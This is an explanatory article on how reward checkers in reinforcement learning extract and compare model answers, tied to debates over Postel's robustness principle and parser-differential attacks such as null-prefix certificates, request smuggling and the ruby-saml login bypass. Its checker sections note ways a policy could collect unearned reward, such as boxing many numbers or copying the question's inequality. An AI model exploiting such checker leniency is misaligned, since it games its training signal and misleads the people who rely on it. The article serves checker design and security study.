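# Strict parsing of model outputs by reward checkers, and the critique of Postel's robustness principle

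## What does a reward checker do with a model's output?

A reward checker is a program that reads a language model's output during training and decides whether it earns a reward. Research papers usually call it a verifier. On a mathematics problem, it looks for the model's final answer and compares it with the correct one. On a programming problem, it runs the model's code against tests. Because models write free text, the same answer can appear in a box or after the words "the answer is", and as a fraction or a decimal, so the checker's developers must decide how much variation to accept. Network engineers faced a similar choice decades earlier, and Postel's principle was that their programs should be liberal in what they accept.

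Reward checkers are used in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Reinforcement learning adjusts a model so that it produces more of the outputs that earn reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the older method behind chat assistants, the reward comes from a second model that has learned people's preferences. RLVR replaces that model with a program, the checker. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of checker errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) trace the term RLVR to the training recipe for Tülu 3, a family of open models, and credit the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with popularizing the method. In a training step, the model being trained, called the policy, writes several responses to the same problem. The checker gives each response a 1 or a 0, and the training algorithm makes the responses that scored above the group's average more likely. No person reads the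 responses during training, so a wrong answer that gets a 1 affects the policy in the same way as a right one.

### From free text to a 1 or a 0

Suppose a four-paragraph response ends "so the total is \boxed{\$1,200.00}", and the gold answer (the reference answer supplied with the problem) is 1200. Prompts often ask models to put the final answer in `\boxed{}`, a command that draws a frame around its contents in LaTeX, a typesetting language for mathematics. The checker's answer extractor finds the box and extracts the string `\$1,200.00`. The checker then parses the string, identifying the kind of object it represents (here an amount of money, elsewhere a fraction, a set or an equation). Next, it normalises the result by removing differences that should not matter, such as the dollar sign, the comma and the two zeros after the point. The result, 1200, equals the gold answer, so the checker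 outputs a 1.

Real code follows this outline closely, though the middle steps are often combined or reordered. NVIDIA's *nemo_rl.environments.dapo_math_verifier*, a module for training runs, has separate functions that extract the last box, strip the box command, normalise the answer, verify it and compute the score. Hugging Face's *Math-Verify*, a widely used library for checking mathematical answers, cleans up units and spacing before parsing.

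A checker can also skip parsing the mathematics and do almost no normalising. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) prints a complete example in about a dozen lines. Its extractor keeps the last box in the response. If there is no box, it takes whatever follows "final answer:", and failing that, whatever follows "answer:". The checker then returns 1.0 if the extracted string is identical to the gold answer and 0.0 otherwise, so an answer of 0.5 scores 0.0 when the gold answer is 1/2.

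That textbook extractor finds boxes with a regular expression, a pattern that matches `\boxed{`, then one or more characters other than braces, then `}`. It matches `\boxed{42}` but not `\boxed{\frac{1}{2}}`, because the fraction contains braces. If the same response had boxed an intermediate result of 3 earlier, the extractor would return 3 instead of one-half. A looser pattern that stops at the first closing brace would return the fragment `\frac{1`. NVIDIA's *Equivalence Match*, a documentation page for people who build checkers, warns about this second failure. Both failures occur because classical regular expressions can't pair brackets nested to any depth, which requires counting. The usual fix is to keep a count that goes up at each opening brace and down at each closing one, and to end the answer when the count reaches zero.

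To state exactly which strings a checker should accept, a designer can write a grammar, a finite set of rules that defines the valid strings and no others. A small one for problems with whole-number answers might look like this:

```
response = prose, box, prose
box      = "\boxed{", number, "}"
number   = an optional minus sign, then one or more digits
prose    = any text that does not contain "\boxed{"
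```

A recognizer for this grammar is a program that accepts all and only the strings that fit its rules. It accepts a response containing `\boxed{18}` and rejects one containing `\boxed{18 dollars}`. Strict parsing means accepting only input that matches a declared grammar, as this recognizer does, and repairing nothing. Lenient parsing means accepting malformed or ambiguous input by guessing what the writer meant. A lenient checker might drop the word "dollars", which is probably harmless here.

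Either policy can produce errors. A false positive is a wrong response that the checker rewards, and a false negative is a correct response that it rejects. Gupta and Joshi define the false positive rate as the probability that the checker gives a reward of 1 when the designer intended 0, and the false negative rate as the probability that it gives 0 when the designer intended 1. The two rates therefore have different denominators. If a model writes 60 correct and 40 wrong responses, and the checker rejects 6 of the correct ones and rewards 2 of the wrong ones, the false negative rate is 6 in 60, or 10%, and the false positive rate is 2 in 40, or 5%.

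Finding a checker's errors normally requires someone who knows the right verdict. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, avoids this by rewriting gold answers in ways that cannot change their meaning, such as adding a full stop at the end. If a checker rejects the rewritten answer, that is a false negative. Rewrites that do change the meaning expose false positives in the same way. Xin also counts crashes and timeouts separately; otherwise, a checker that crashed on every input would have a false positive rate of zero.

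### Five extractors, one sentence

Suppose a problem asks how many dollars a stallholder earns each day. The gold answer is 18, and the policy's response ends "\boxed{18} dollars a day, or \boxed{126} a week". A person would see a correct answer followed by an unnecessary remark. Whether a checker marks it correct depends on the rule in its extractor.

| Extraction rule | What it reads | Reward |
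|---|---|---|
| First box | 18 | 1 |
| Last box | 126 | 0 |
| Last number in the text | 126 | 0 |
| Any box that matches the gold answer | 18 | 1 |
| Exactly one box, otherwise no answer | nothing | 0 |

The text and the mathematics are the same in every row. Small edits to the text change the verdicts again. If the policy puts the weekly figure first ("\boxed{126} a week, or \boxed{18} dollars a day"), the first-box rule drops to 0 while the last-box and last-number rules rise to 1. If it keeps the original order but leaves the 126 unboxed, every rule gives 1 except the last-number rule, which still extracts 126.

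Models often box or state intermediate results before they finish working, so NVIDIA's page advises taking the last marker. Its own sample code for multiple-choice questions nevertheless searches for "Answer:" and keeps the first match, so a response that proposes B and then corrects itself to C would count as B. The last-number rule returns something from almost any response, so it can look dependable even when it picks up the wrong number. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a book about failed training runs, describes a model that used all 512 of its allowed tokens (the word fragments in which models write) on preliminary reasoning and never reached the box. A fallback pattern then took an intermediate number as the answer. That happened in an evaluation, but the same code in a reward checker would have based the reward on that number.

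The any-match rule is peculiar because it needs the gold answer to determine which number counts as the response's answer. The stallholder sentence earns a 1 if the gold answer is 18, and the same text would earn a 1 on a different problem whose gold answer was 126. A response that boxed every whole number from 1 to 200 would pass on both problems. NVIDIA's sample code for symbolic mathematics uses a related test, which accepts a response if any expression parsed from it equals any expression parsed from the gold answer. How easily a wrong response could pass that test depends on how many candidate expressions the parser returns.

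The rule that requires exactly one box comes from Verma, whose extractor counts the occurrences of `\boxed{` and returns nothing unless the count is one. Both this rule and the last-box rule give the stallholder response a 0, the last-box rule because the answer it extracts is wrong and Verma's because it extracts no answer. The policy gets the same reward in both cases unless the designer assigns different ones.

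The strict extractor's 0 is a false negative by the person's reading, since 18 a day is correct. But if the prompt asked for one final answer in one box, the response broke the instruction, and a designer might well intend a 0. Gupta and Joshi remark that the intended reward is already a choice, and ambiguous text makes that choice hard to avoid, because nobody can count a checker's errors on such responses before deciding which reading is right.

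### Location, notation and equality

The five rules differ only in where they look for the answer. A checker can also be lenient in which notations it parses and in what it counts as equal. *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) describes failures at all three steps in the old evaluator for Hugging Face's public ranking of open models. The evaluator looked for a fixed closing sentence, so a model that concluded "he has \boxed{5} cars" got no credit. When the sentence was there, the parser could still misread the answer; it read the equation 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0 as the number 0. When parsing succeeded, the comparison could fail, because the evaluator did not round and treated 0.333333 as different from 1/3.

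Some public checkers look for the answer in one fixed place, while others try a long series of fallbacks. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJury*, extract numeric answers by trying, in order, the text after a "####" marker, the last box, phrases such as "final answer is", whole numbers with commas, and finally the last number in the response. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, compared nine extractors from public repositories and found that they do five different things when they can't read an answer in a response. Several return nothing, others return the string "[invalid]", and one returns the entire response. Lyu scored multiple-choice questions by the first character of the extractor's output, so with that last extractor, a response that opened with the word "Answer" counted as option A. This would not have happened in the extractor's own training code, which applies the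 function only to a box inside answer tags.

Two lenient checkers can read the same notation as different values. Given "10%", the code of Laddha and colleagues removes the percent sign and keeps 10, while Hugging Face's library converts the string to 0.1. The library also repairs some malformed LaTeX, for example by reading a fraction command followed by bare digits, "frac13", as 1/3. For use in rewards, though, its documentation recommends switching off the repair of malformed operators, so that the policy has to write valid LaTeX to be rewarded.

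Checkers vary most in how they test equality. The strictest test, used in the textbook code, is string identity. Numeric comparison allows a tolerance that varies between checkers. Laddha and colleagues use a relative difference of one part in a billion, a sample on NVIDIA's page uses one in a million, and one checker in Xin's audit uses one in ten thousand, which is loose enough to accept 10,001 for 10,000. Symbolic comparison tests whether two expressions are mathematically the same, so x(x + 1) matches x² + x. The result can depend on which expression is the gold answer. Math-Verify accepts the interval (1, 2) when the gold answer is the inequality 1 < x < 2, but rejects the inequality when the gold answer is the interval. Its developers chose this asymmetry because a model asked to solve an inequality could otherwise copy it from the question and collect the reward.

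A designer can set location, notation and equality separately, and these choices affect the measured accuracy by different amounts. *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* (2026) reports results for one set of Qwen3-8B responses to 500 competition problems under three scorers. Accuracy was 18.55% when the scorer looked only for an "Answer:" line, 78.15% when it also looked in the box, and 96.35% when Math-Verify's symbolic comparison replaced string matching. Verma's recipe combines the one-box rule with Math-Verify, so a single box containing 0.5 earns full reward when the gold answer is 1/2. The combination makes sense because arithmetic is enough to establish that 0.5 equals 1/2, while picking 18 over 126 in the stallholder response requires a guess about what the writer meant.

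Researchers also differ in how they treat responses that a checker cannot parse. Lyu's study counts them as wrong, because an extractor allowed to skip items could raise its accuracy by skipping the hard ones. Laddha and colleagues left them out of their evaluation of judges. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes a reproduction of DeepSeek-R1 whose answer reward was 2 for a full match, −1.5 for a partial mismatch, and −2 for an answer that was missing or that the checker could not parse. None of these conventions settles which reading should count, or what the reward should be, when the checker can read a response in more than one way, as it can the stallholder's.

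## What did Postel's principle say, and why was it criticised?

Jon Postel, who edited the specifications of the early internet, first published his advice with a condition: a program should overlook errors in a message only where the meaning is still clear. The stallholder's response, with its two boxes, would arguably fail that condition. Most later quotations leave the condition out. Some critics have attacked the shortened advice, while others argue that programs cannot always follow even the full version.

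### The wording from 1980 to 1989

Internet engineers publish their specifications in a numbered series called Requests for Comments (RFCs). Two RFCs from January 1980 contained Postel's advice. One of them, *DoD standard Internet Protocol* (1980), or RFC 760, specified the Internet Protocol (IP), which moves data between networks in self-contained packets called datagrams. Postel expected that different people would write programs for IP and might interpret his text differently, however explicit he tried to be. He therefore advised that a program should be conservative when sending and liberal when receiving. By liberal he meant that it should accept any datagram it can interpret and "not object to technical errors where the meaning is still clear".

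*DoD standard Transmission Control Protocol* (1980), or RFC 761, covered the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), which turns datagrams into a reliable, ordered stream. Under the heading "Robustness Principle", Postel gave the advice in a single sentence, with no condition about meaning: "be conservative in what you do, be liberal in what you accept from others". He revised both specifications in September 1981. *Internet Protocol* (1981), RFC 791, kept the condition about meaning and strengthened "should" to "must". *Transmission Control Protocol* (1981), RFC 793, repeated the short sentence.

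| Document | Date | Force | Condition or warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFC 760 (IP) | January 1980 | "should" | Tolerate errors where the meaning is still clear |
| RFC 761 (TCP) | January 1980 | "should" | None |
| RFC 791 (IP) | September 1981 | "must" | Tolerate errors where the meaning is still clear |
| RFC 793 (TCP) | September 1981 | "will" | None |
| RFC 1122 (all layers) | October 1989 | "general rule" | Assume that some senders are malevolent |

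People remember the short TCP sentence. Allman (2011), in *The Robustness Principle Reconsidered*, quotes it from RFC 793 and dates the principle to 1981. SFU's *Interoperability, Robustness and Security*, a university course page, gives the same wording. The longer version is obscure enough to be misattributed. Sassaman, Patterson and Bratus (2012), in *A Patch for Postel's Robustness Principle*, rest part of their argument on its condition about clear meaning, but they credit that condition to RFC 761, where it does not appear. The "must" in their quotation matches RFC 791.

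Even Postel's IP specification, RFC 791, made exceptions to liberal receiving. A datagram can carry a list in which machines along its route record the time. If the list has some room left but too little for a whole timestamp, RFC 791 requires the machine to discard the datagram as faulty, so implementers did not have to guess how to handle it.

The 1989 version appears in *Requirements for Internet Hosts* (RFC 1122), which Robert Braden edited for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that develops internet standards. It reverses the order of the maxim ("Be liberal in what you accept, and conservative in what you send") and extends it to every layer of network software. The document says programmers should prepare for every conceivable error and assume that the network "is filled with malevolent entities" who send packets designed to do the most damage. Braden added that the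 internet's most serious problems had nevertheless come from improbable accidents, which malicious people would never have been devious enough to invent.

Braden's example of good tolerance is narrow. If a specification defines four error codes and a fifth arrives, the program may log it but must not break. He also limited the "liberal" half in the surrounding pages, recommending that programs always count abnormal events and let administrators see the counts. Some administrators would have to adjust correct systems to work with faulty ones, but he wanted the default settings to follow the official protocol, because otherwise the internet would never converge on it. A program written this way would still tolerate many faults, but it would keep a record of them.

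### What tolerance did for early networks

Allman wrote the mail program Sendmail while the standard for internet mail was being drafted, and he explains the principle as a response to imperfect specifications. Two engineers can each satisfy an ambiguous specification and still produce programs that can't communicate. Any two programs are most likely to work together if every sender keeps to the narrowest reading and every receiver allows the widest. Experience on the Arpanet, the internet's predecessor, had shown how hard it was to make programs work together by ad hoc means.

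Allman also describes how much work it took to make systems work together without relying much on tolerance. At the first InterOp conference, companies brought their versions of the Network File System, a protocol for sharing files between machines. Most had tested only against their own systems and possibly those of Sun, the original developer. Before the public came in, their engineers spent 11 days in one room, with long nights of argument over ambiguities in the specification. By the end, most of the systems worked with all the others, and the work had improved the standard. Few protocols get that much attention, and a tolerant receiver can work around disagreements about the specification that the receiver's author didn't know existed.

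Thomson and Schinazi (2023) criticise the principle in *Maintaining Robust Protocols*, but they agree that it suited a young network. A deployed protocol with flaws is far more useful than a perfect one that nobody has built, and they think that publishing specifications promptly, flaws included, probably contributed a good deal to the internet's success. They report that many engineers consider the principle instrumental in that success. This judgement rests on experience, since there is no internet that developed with strict receivers to compare against.

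Tolerance can also make a protocol easier to extend. Allman imagines a packet with a field X that holds a parameter when option A is on and must be zero otherwise. A conservative sender writes the zero, and a liberal receiver ignores X unless A is on. If version 2 adds an option B that also uses X, old receivers can't provide B, but they keep working when a version 2 packet arrives. Receivers that required the zero would reject every packet that used the new option.

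Thomson and Schinazi reply that engineers sometimes mistake good design for the robustness principle. A specification can state in advance how a receiver must handle a field or message it does not recognise. The unknown item is then expected input, and a receiver that skips it as instructed is following the specification. On this view, the specification for Allman's old receivers needed one more sentence, telling them to ignore X when A is off. Without it, they depended on every implementer choosing to be lenient in the same way.

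### How tolerated errors become permanent

Allman follows his extension example with one in which tolerance does harm. Suppose a field Y is reserved for future use and must be zero, as six bits of the TCP header were in RFC 793. A careless programmer never sets Y, so the program sends whatever was in memory, probably leaking information as well. Every liberal receiver ignores Y, so the fault has no visible effect until version 3 of the protocol gives the field a meaning. Receivers then interpret the leftover contents as a request. If the careless program is popular, the designers may be unable to use the field.

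In some of Allman's real cases, software guessed at missing information. Sendmail accepted sender addresses that lacked a domain name and added the local one. This worked in most companies but failed in hosted environments, and it put very little pressure on developers to fix the faulty mail programs. Web browsers accepted pages with missing closing tags and had to guess where the tags belonged. These improper pages became so common that they turned into a de facto standard.

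Thomson and Schinazi call this process protocol decay. A program tolerates a mistake, the mistake spreads because it causes no trouble, and eventually every new program has to tolerate it too. They credit Marshall Rose with noticing some of this in 2001. Their detailed example comes from TLS, the protocol that encrypts web connections. A client's opening message can carry extensions in any order, but some widely deployed servers closed the connection if the last extension was empty. Client developers had to learn about the bug and arrange their messages to avoid it.

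This example is slightly odd evidence against liberal acceptance, because the faulty servers were rejecting a valid message. The clients adapted by sending less than the standard allowed, which is close to Braden's advice to avoid legal but obscure features. The example does show a bug becoming a rule that was not in any specification. Sendmail's addresses and the unclosed tags are better examples of receivers letting other people's errors persist.

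Thomson and Schinazi conclude from observing deployed protocols that a network tends to settle into one of two stable states. If most existing programs are strict, a faulty new program fails on first contact, so its developer has to fix it before anyone can use it. If most are permissive, the faulty program works and stays in use, which gives the next developer a strong incentive to accept the same fault. Both states persist because a new program has to work with the programs already deployed, whatever the specification requires. A lone strict program in a permissive network mostly loses traffic. The argument is based on incentives and a few well-known protocols, and doesn't include a count of how many protocols ended up in each state.

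Thomson and Schinazi call their remedy "virtuous intolerance". When a message breaks the specification, or falls into a gap in it, the receiver should raise a fatal error instead of attempting a recovery, so that somebody notices the fault. Several conditions have to hold for this to help:

- Enough programs must be strict that a new one soon meets them.
- The specification must clearly support the rejection. Otherwise strictness produces workarounds and splits the community.
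- The error must reach someone who can fix it, preferably with a message that explains what went wrong.

Thomson and Schinazi credit explicit error messages in QUIC, a newer transport protocol, with helping implementers improve their software. Some old programs will never change, and strict enforcement deliberately excludes them. Thomson and Schinazi accept this but want designers to find out first who would be excluded, since fracturing a protocol can do more harm than the tolerance that strictness was meant to correct.

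The advice applies only where developers can update deployed software. A strict receiver pressures the author of a faulty sender to fix it, but this doesn't help if the author has gone or the device can't be updated. For systems that change slowly, Thomson and Schinazi allow temporary workarounds in the spirit of Postel's principle, with a documented plan for removing them.

### Inputs that no program can fully check

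Allman's other complaint was about security. He says the principle came from an internet whose users cooperated, whereas an attacker can now put arbitrary data into a database result or a reply from a domain-name server. Geer (2010), in *Vulnerable Compliance*, had already asked whether the principle was still consistent with security. Allman proposes adjusting the tolerance to the risk. The mail standard requires programs to allow lines of up to 998 characters, and he thinks accepting longer ones is probably fine. A digital certificate, which is used to confirm someone's identity, usually arrives in an encoding that uses 65 different characters. He would reject a certificate containing any other character, because it might be part of an attack.

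He also warns against excessive strictness. For example, many websites refuse email addresses that contain a plus sign, although such addresses are legal and useful. He concludes that programmers should apply the principle in moderation, but leaves them to decide what counts as moderate. Sassaman and colleagues agree with much of this but want a more definite limit, based on how much computing power a program needs to tell valid input from invalid.

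Their argument treats all the valid messages of a protocol as a language, in the mathematical sense of a set of strings. The receiver has to act as a recognizer for that set. Languages fall into classes according to the simplest machine that can recognise them, in an ordering called the Chomsky hierarchy:

| Class | Example | Machine required |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | Packets in which every field has a fixed length | Finite-state machine, with a fixed amount of memory |
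| Context-free | Brackets nested to any depth | The same with a stack, a pile of notes it can add to and remove from |
| Context-sensitive | Messages that contain the same string of any length twice over | A machine whose memory is limited by the length of the input |
| Recursively enumerable | Computer programs that eventually stop | A Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory |

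A regular expression is only as powerful as a finite-state machine, so it has trouble matching the nested braces in a boxed fraction. Sassaman and colleagues cite this mismatch as a familiar example of a check that is too weak for its input.

The last class includes languages that no program can recognise reliably. The standard example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop. Suppose a checker H always determined this correctly. Someone could then write a program D that reads the text of any program and uses H to check whether that program would stop when given its own text. D runs forever if H outputs "stops", and stops if H outputs "runs forever". When D is given its own text, H's output about D is therefore wrong in either case, so H can't exist.

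The same reasoning applies to any message format expressive enough to contain arbitrary programs. Suppose a message is valid only if the program inside it eventually stops. A perfect recognizer for such messages would be an H, so nobody can build one, even with more testing or a bigger team. Computer scientists call such a problem undecidable. Sassaman and colleagues use this to argue against a liberal reading of Postel. RFC 1122 asks programmers to deal with every conceivable error, which is impossible if nobody can always tell which inputs are errors, so the principle cannot cover such protocols at all.

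*The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity*, an earlier article by Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, uses SQL as a practical example. SQL, the language in which programs query databases, became as powerful as a general programming language when it gained recursive queries. Attackers exploit websites by submitting text that contains SQL, and developers often try to filter it out with regular expressions. The article recommends working out the small part of SQL that an application needs, writing a grammar for it, and generating a parser from the grammar. Undecidability prevents any program from accepting all valid input in the full language and nothing else, but a recognizer for the smaller language can be perfect. A designer who is willing to refuse some valid input can therefore still check the rest.

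The article overstates one step. A sidebar describes the languages that Turing machines can recognise as undecidable, but only some of them are, since they also include the regular languages. Many dangerous formats are decidable, and for these Sassaman and colleagues make a more ordinary argument. In a context-sensitive format, which is decidable, whether one piece of a message is valid can depend on another piece that the program read much earlier. The programmer checking the later piece may no longer have the earlier one to hand, and code reviewers have the same trouble. This fits common experience, though they support their broader claim, that complex input languages lead to insecurity, with examples rather than a measured comparison of protocols.

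### Clear meaning depends on the other messages

Sassaman and colleagues argue that a receiver can't tell whether a message meets Postel's condition about clear meaning by examining that message alone. To know what a damaged message might be confused with, the receiver has to know which other messages are possible, so clarity is a property of the whole protocol.

If a protocol has only two commands, SEND and QUIT, a receiver can safely repair "SEN" to SEND, because no other command is missing just one letter. If the designers later add a third command, SEEN, the same message could be either SEND or SEEN with a letter missing, and the unchanged repair code will sometimes carry out the wrong one.

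Repair is dangerous in formats that put a length before each piece of data, as many protocols do. In "5HELLO3BYE", for example, 5 and 3 are the lengths of the two words. If noise turns the 5 into a 4, the receiver reads "HELL" and then looks for the next length at the letter O, so it can no longer tell where the later pieces begin. A checksum, a number that lets the receiver detect damage, may come too late to help, or the receiver may misidentify it, since it uses the same lengths to find the checksum. Sassaman and colleagues therefore want designers to avoid length fields and keep to regular or context-free languages.

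Braden's fifth error code passes their test. It occupies a fixed-size field, so a receiver can easily tolerate an unknown value there without reading the rest of the message differently. By contrast, an error that moves the boundaries between fields can change the meaning of everything that follows.

"A Patch for Postel's Robustness Principle" replaces the liberal half of the principle with three rules. The first is "Be definite about what you accept." The second is to treat expected inputs as a formal language, generate the recognizer from its grammar, and give the recognizer no more computing power than that language needs. The third is to treat computing power in input handling as a privilege and reduce it wherever possible, because an attacker who takes control of a powerful parser can use that power. The paper cites early IP software as a warning. Attackers could exploit its weak packet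 parsers, and most of the protocol's options fell out of normal use. Accepting those options liberally had not kept them usable, because network operators came to treat packets containing them as suspicious.

### How much of this did Postel get wrong?

Postel's defenders say that the critics are attacking a misreading of his principle. In *OT*, a message to a Unix history mailing list, Levine (2024) responded to a claim that the group behind the 2012 patch essentially rejects the principle by saying that the group actually understands it. People who knew Postel had told Levine that Postel wanted programs to be tolerant where a specification is ambiguous, but did not mean that they should accept input that is wrong. On this reading, a program should be prepared for invalid input so that it can reject it.

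That account is second-hand, and the published texts only partly support it. RFC 760 does present the advice as a response to differing interpretations. But it also says programs should not reject input for "technical errors" if they can still understand it, and such errors seem to include some input that is plainly wrong.

Another defence reads the principle even more strictly. In *Searching for a quote*, a thread among network operators, Thomas (2015) quotes Eygene Ryabinkin's view that a sender should use the smallest possible part of a protocol and a receiver should be ready for all of it. This reading is compatible with strict parsing, because a recognizer that accepts every string in the grammar and nothing else satisfies it fully. A website that refuses a legal plus sign would violate the principle.

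Thomson and Schinazi softened their position over successive drafts. A draft from March 2018, the IETF's *Elephants Out, Donkeys In* (2018), had "postel-was-wrong" in its file name, and another version was titled *The Harmful Consequences of the Robustness Principle*. In July 2022, the draft *Protocol Maintenance* (2022) still said the principle was almost always the incorrect solution to imperfect specifications. By October, the draft of *Maintaining Robust Protocols* (2022) objected only to applying it too broadly. The final text uses "almost always the incorrect solution" to describe ignoring faulty or ambiguous input. The Internet Architecture Board, the committee that published the document, recorded "broad but not unanimous approval" and noted concerns about how widely the guidance applies.

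*Postel's Law again* (2017), a blog post on digital preservation, argues that most of the objections do not apply to archives, which only receive data. An archive that refused a malformed web page would lose it, and the page's author may no longer be around to fix it. Thomson and Schinazi limit their argument to systems that people can update, which allows for this exception.

Thomson and Schinazi also allow flexibility inside protocols that people do maintain, with web pages as their example. Allman had listed browsers' tolerance of bad HTML among the failures, but they note that flexible input makes a format more accessible to non-experts. The two views are easier to reconcile now that the HTML standard specifies how browsers must parse malformed pages, so each browser's developers no longer have to invent their own repair for a missing tag.

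Internet routing went through a similar change. Routers use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to tell one another which routes they can offer. They often build these announcements from ones they have received, sometimes copying details without checking them, so a router that sends an invalid announcement may only be passing on another router's mistake. The 2006 standard required the receiver of an invalid announcement to reset its whole session with the sender, but few implementations did so. Many treated only the affected route as withdrawn and kept the session open. In 2015 the IETF documented that practice and specified exactly what routers must do for different kinds of error.

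## What is a parser differential?

A program that repairs a faulty message by guessing creates another risk when a second program reads the same message. Suppose one receiver turns the damaged command SEN into SEND and another turns it into SEEN. Both commands are valid, and each receiver may work well enough on its own, but the two have a parser differential, which means they interpret the same input differently. This matters for security because many systems use one component to inspect a message and another to act on it. If the two interpret the message differently, the second acts on an interpretation that the first did not inspect.

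### Encoders, decoders and dialects

Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues (2011), in *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory*, describe the problem with three symbols. M is the message a sender means to convey. An encoder E turns it into a string of bytes, E(M), and the receiver's decoder D turns the bytes back into a message. Communication works when D(E(M)) = M. An attacker looks for messages where

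D(E(M)) ≠ M

because the receiver may then do something that the sender never asked for. The definition covers only how programs read a message. If two programs both recover M and then respond to it differently, Sassaman and colleagues treat that as a separate kind of fault.

Two receivers that get the same bytes x have a parser differential at x if their decoders return different results, D₁(x) ≠ D₂(x). At most one of them can then have recovered what the sender meant. This definition also covers bytes that no honest encoder would produce, for which there is no original message M.

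Programs that follow the same specification usually agree on nearly everything. Sassaman and colleagues call the programs' versions of a protocol "mutually intelligible dialects". Ordinary traffic uses only what the dialects share, so the programs can exchange messages for years without anyone noticing a difference. But an attacker can write a message that the programs interpret differently.

### A certificate with two owners

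A browser that opens an encrypted connection to www.bank.com uses a certificate to check that the machine at the other end belongs to the bank. The certificate is a file that ties a website's name to a cryptographic key. A certificate authority, an organisation that browsers trust, checks who owns the name and signs the file. In the summer of 2009, *Null Prefix Attacks Against SSL/TLS Certificates* (Marlinspike, 2009) and *PKI Layer Cake* (Kaminsky, Sassaman and Patterson, 2009) showed how an attacker could obtain a properly signed certificate that browsers would accept for somebody else's site.

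The attack depends on two ways of storing text. A certificate stores a name as a length followed by that many characters. Programs in the language C usually store no length and mark the end of the text with a null byte, a byte whose value is zero. Consider this name, in which `\0` stands for one null byte:

`www.bank.com\0.badguy.com`

1. The attacker, who owns badguy.com, asks an authority for a certificate in this name. It is 24 characters long, counting the null byte as one.
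2. The authority's software goes by the stored length and reads all 24 characters. Most authorities checked only who owned the main domain at the end of a name and ignored whatever came before it. The authority therefore emails the registered owner of badguy.com, and the attacker approves the request.
3. The authority signs the certificate.
4. The attacker intercepts a victim's connection to the bank and presents the certificate.
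5. The victim's browser treats the name as C text and stops at the null byte, after 12 characters. It has read www.bank.com, which is the site the victim wanted, and the signature is valid, so it accepts the connection.

Here M is the full 24-character name. The authority's decoder returns M, while the browser's decoder returns www.bank.com. The attacker didn't have to break the signature or alter the certificate after the authority signed it. The fault was worse in Firefox's certificate library, where a name that began with an asterisk and a null byte matched every site, so one certificate could impersonate them all.

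Kaminsky and colleagues also describe a parser differential that needs no unusual characters. A certificate can contain several Common Names, the field that holds the site's name. The widely used OpenSSL library returned the first one, Internet Explorer's library accepted all of them, and Firefox's accepted only the last. If an authority relied on OpenSSL, an attacker could list badguy.com first and the bank last, and both browsers would accept the certificate for the bank. The first-box, any-match and last-box extractors get different results from the stallholder's answer in much the same way.

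*A Survey of Parser Differential Anti-Patterns*, by Ali and Smith, describes an earlier null-byte problem, from 2000. A web shop's software accepted only file names ending in "html", but the code that opened the files stopped reading the name at a null byte placed before that ending, so it returned a forbidden file.

### Where one web request ends and the next begins

A request to a large website often passes through an intermediary before it reaches the origin server, the machine that produces the page. The intermediary may be a gateway that filters requests, or a cache that keeps copies of pages. To save time, it can send many users' requests back to back over one connection. HTTP/1.1, a version of the web's protocol still common between such machines, has no labels that match requests to responses. Both machines have to work out where each request ends and get the same result.

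A request can state the size of its whole body at the start, or it can send the body in chunks, each preceded by its own size, with a chunk of size zero marking the end. If the two machines read a size differently, bytes that the intermediary counted as part of one request can look to the origin server like the start of another. Security researchers call this request smuggling. The extra request bypasses the intermediary's access rules because the intermediary never examined it. Responses can also be matched to the wrong requests, so one user may receive a page meant for another.

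In *The HTTP Garden*, Kallus, Anantharaman and colleagues (2024) found that servers disagreed about the chunk size "0_ff", which is invalid because chunk sizes are hexadecimal numbers and may not contain underscores. Apache Traffic Server, an intermediary, read the longest valid prefix, 0, and forwarded the text unchanged. Several Python web servers parsed the same text with Python's standard integer function, which has ignored underscores between digits since version 3.6, so they read 255. Some of their developers may have introduced the bug just by updating Python. Either machine could have prevented an attack that exploits this disagreement by rejecting the request.

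Parsers also disagreed about valid numbers. The standard allows a body length to start with a zero, but the LiteSpeed server read numbers with a leading zero as base 8, so it would have read "010" as eight, where most other software would read ten. The developers of HAProxy, an intermediary that already followed the standard, made it remove leading zeros to protect LiteSpeed servers behind it.

A parser differential belongs to a pair of programs, so it can be hard to say which one is at fault. For example, many servers accept a chunk-size line that ends in a single line-feed character, although the standard requires two characters there. Kallus and colleagues know of no intermediary that makes this bug exploitable, but if someone wrote one, the harmless bug would become a vulnerability without any change to the servers. They argue that every party should therefore be held responsible for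 following the standard.

### One login document, two XML parsers

The two parsers can also be inside the same program. Companies often let employees log in to many applications through one service, an identity provider. SAML is a standard for doing this. The identity provider names the user in a signed document written in XML, which organises data with nested tags. The document reaches the application through the user's own browser, so the application must verify the signature before it trusts the name.

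In March 2025, GitHub's *Sign in as anyone* described a flaw in ruby-saml, an open-source library that applications use for this verification. The library read each document with two XML parsers, REXML and Nokogiri. The signature covers only a small block containing a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the user's details, so the library had to confirm both that the signature matched the block and that the hash matched the details.

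Both parsers searched for the first signature in the document, and an attacker could write a document in which they found different ones. Each stage then compared something from one parser with something from the other:

| Stage | What Nokogiri supplied | What REXML supplied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | A genuine signed block | The genuine signature for that block | Match |
| Hash | Forged user details | A hash of the forged details, which nobody had signed | Match |

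Both stages succeeded even though the signature did not cover the forged details. An attacker with one valid signature from the target organisation's identity provider, which an ordinary user could get by logging in, could log in as anyone. An outside researcher known as ahacker1 and a member of GitHub's security team each found a way to make the parsers read the same document differently. GitHub Security Lab attributes the differences to the handling of document type declarations and namespaces, both standard features of XML. GitHub reported the flaws in November 2024, and a corrected version of the library appeared on 12 March 2025.

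GitHub points out that, even with two parsers, the library would have been safe in this case if it had taken the hash from the block whose signature it had just verified. The initial fix kept both parsers because removing one would have broken compatibility with other software. In December 2025, PortSwigger's *The Fragile Lock* described a new way to bypass logins in version 1.12.4, a patched release that still used both parsers.

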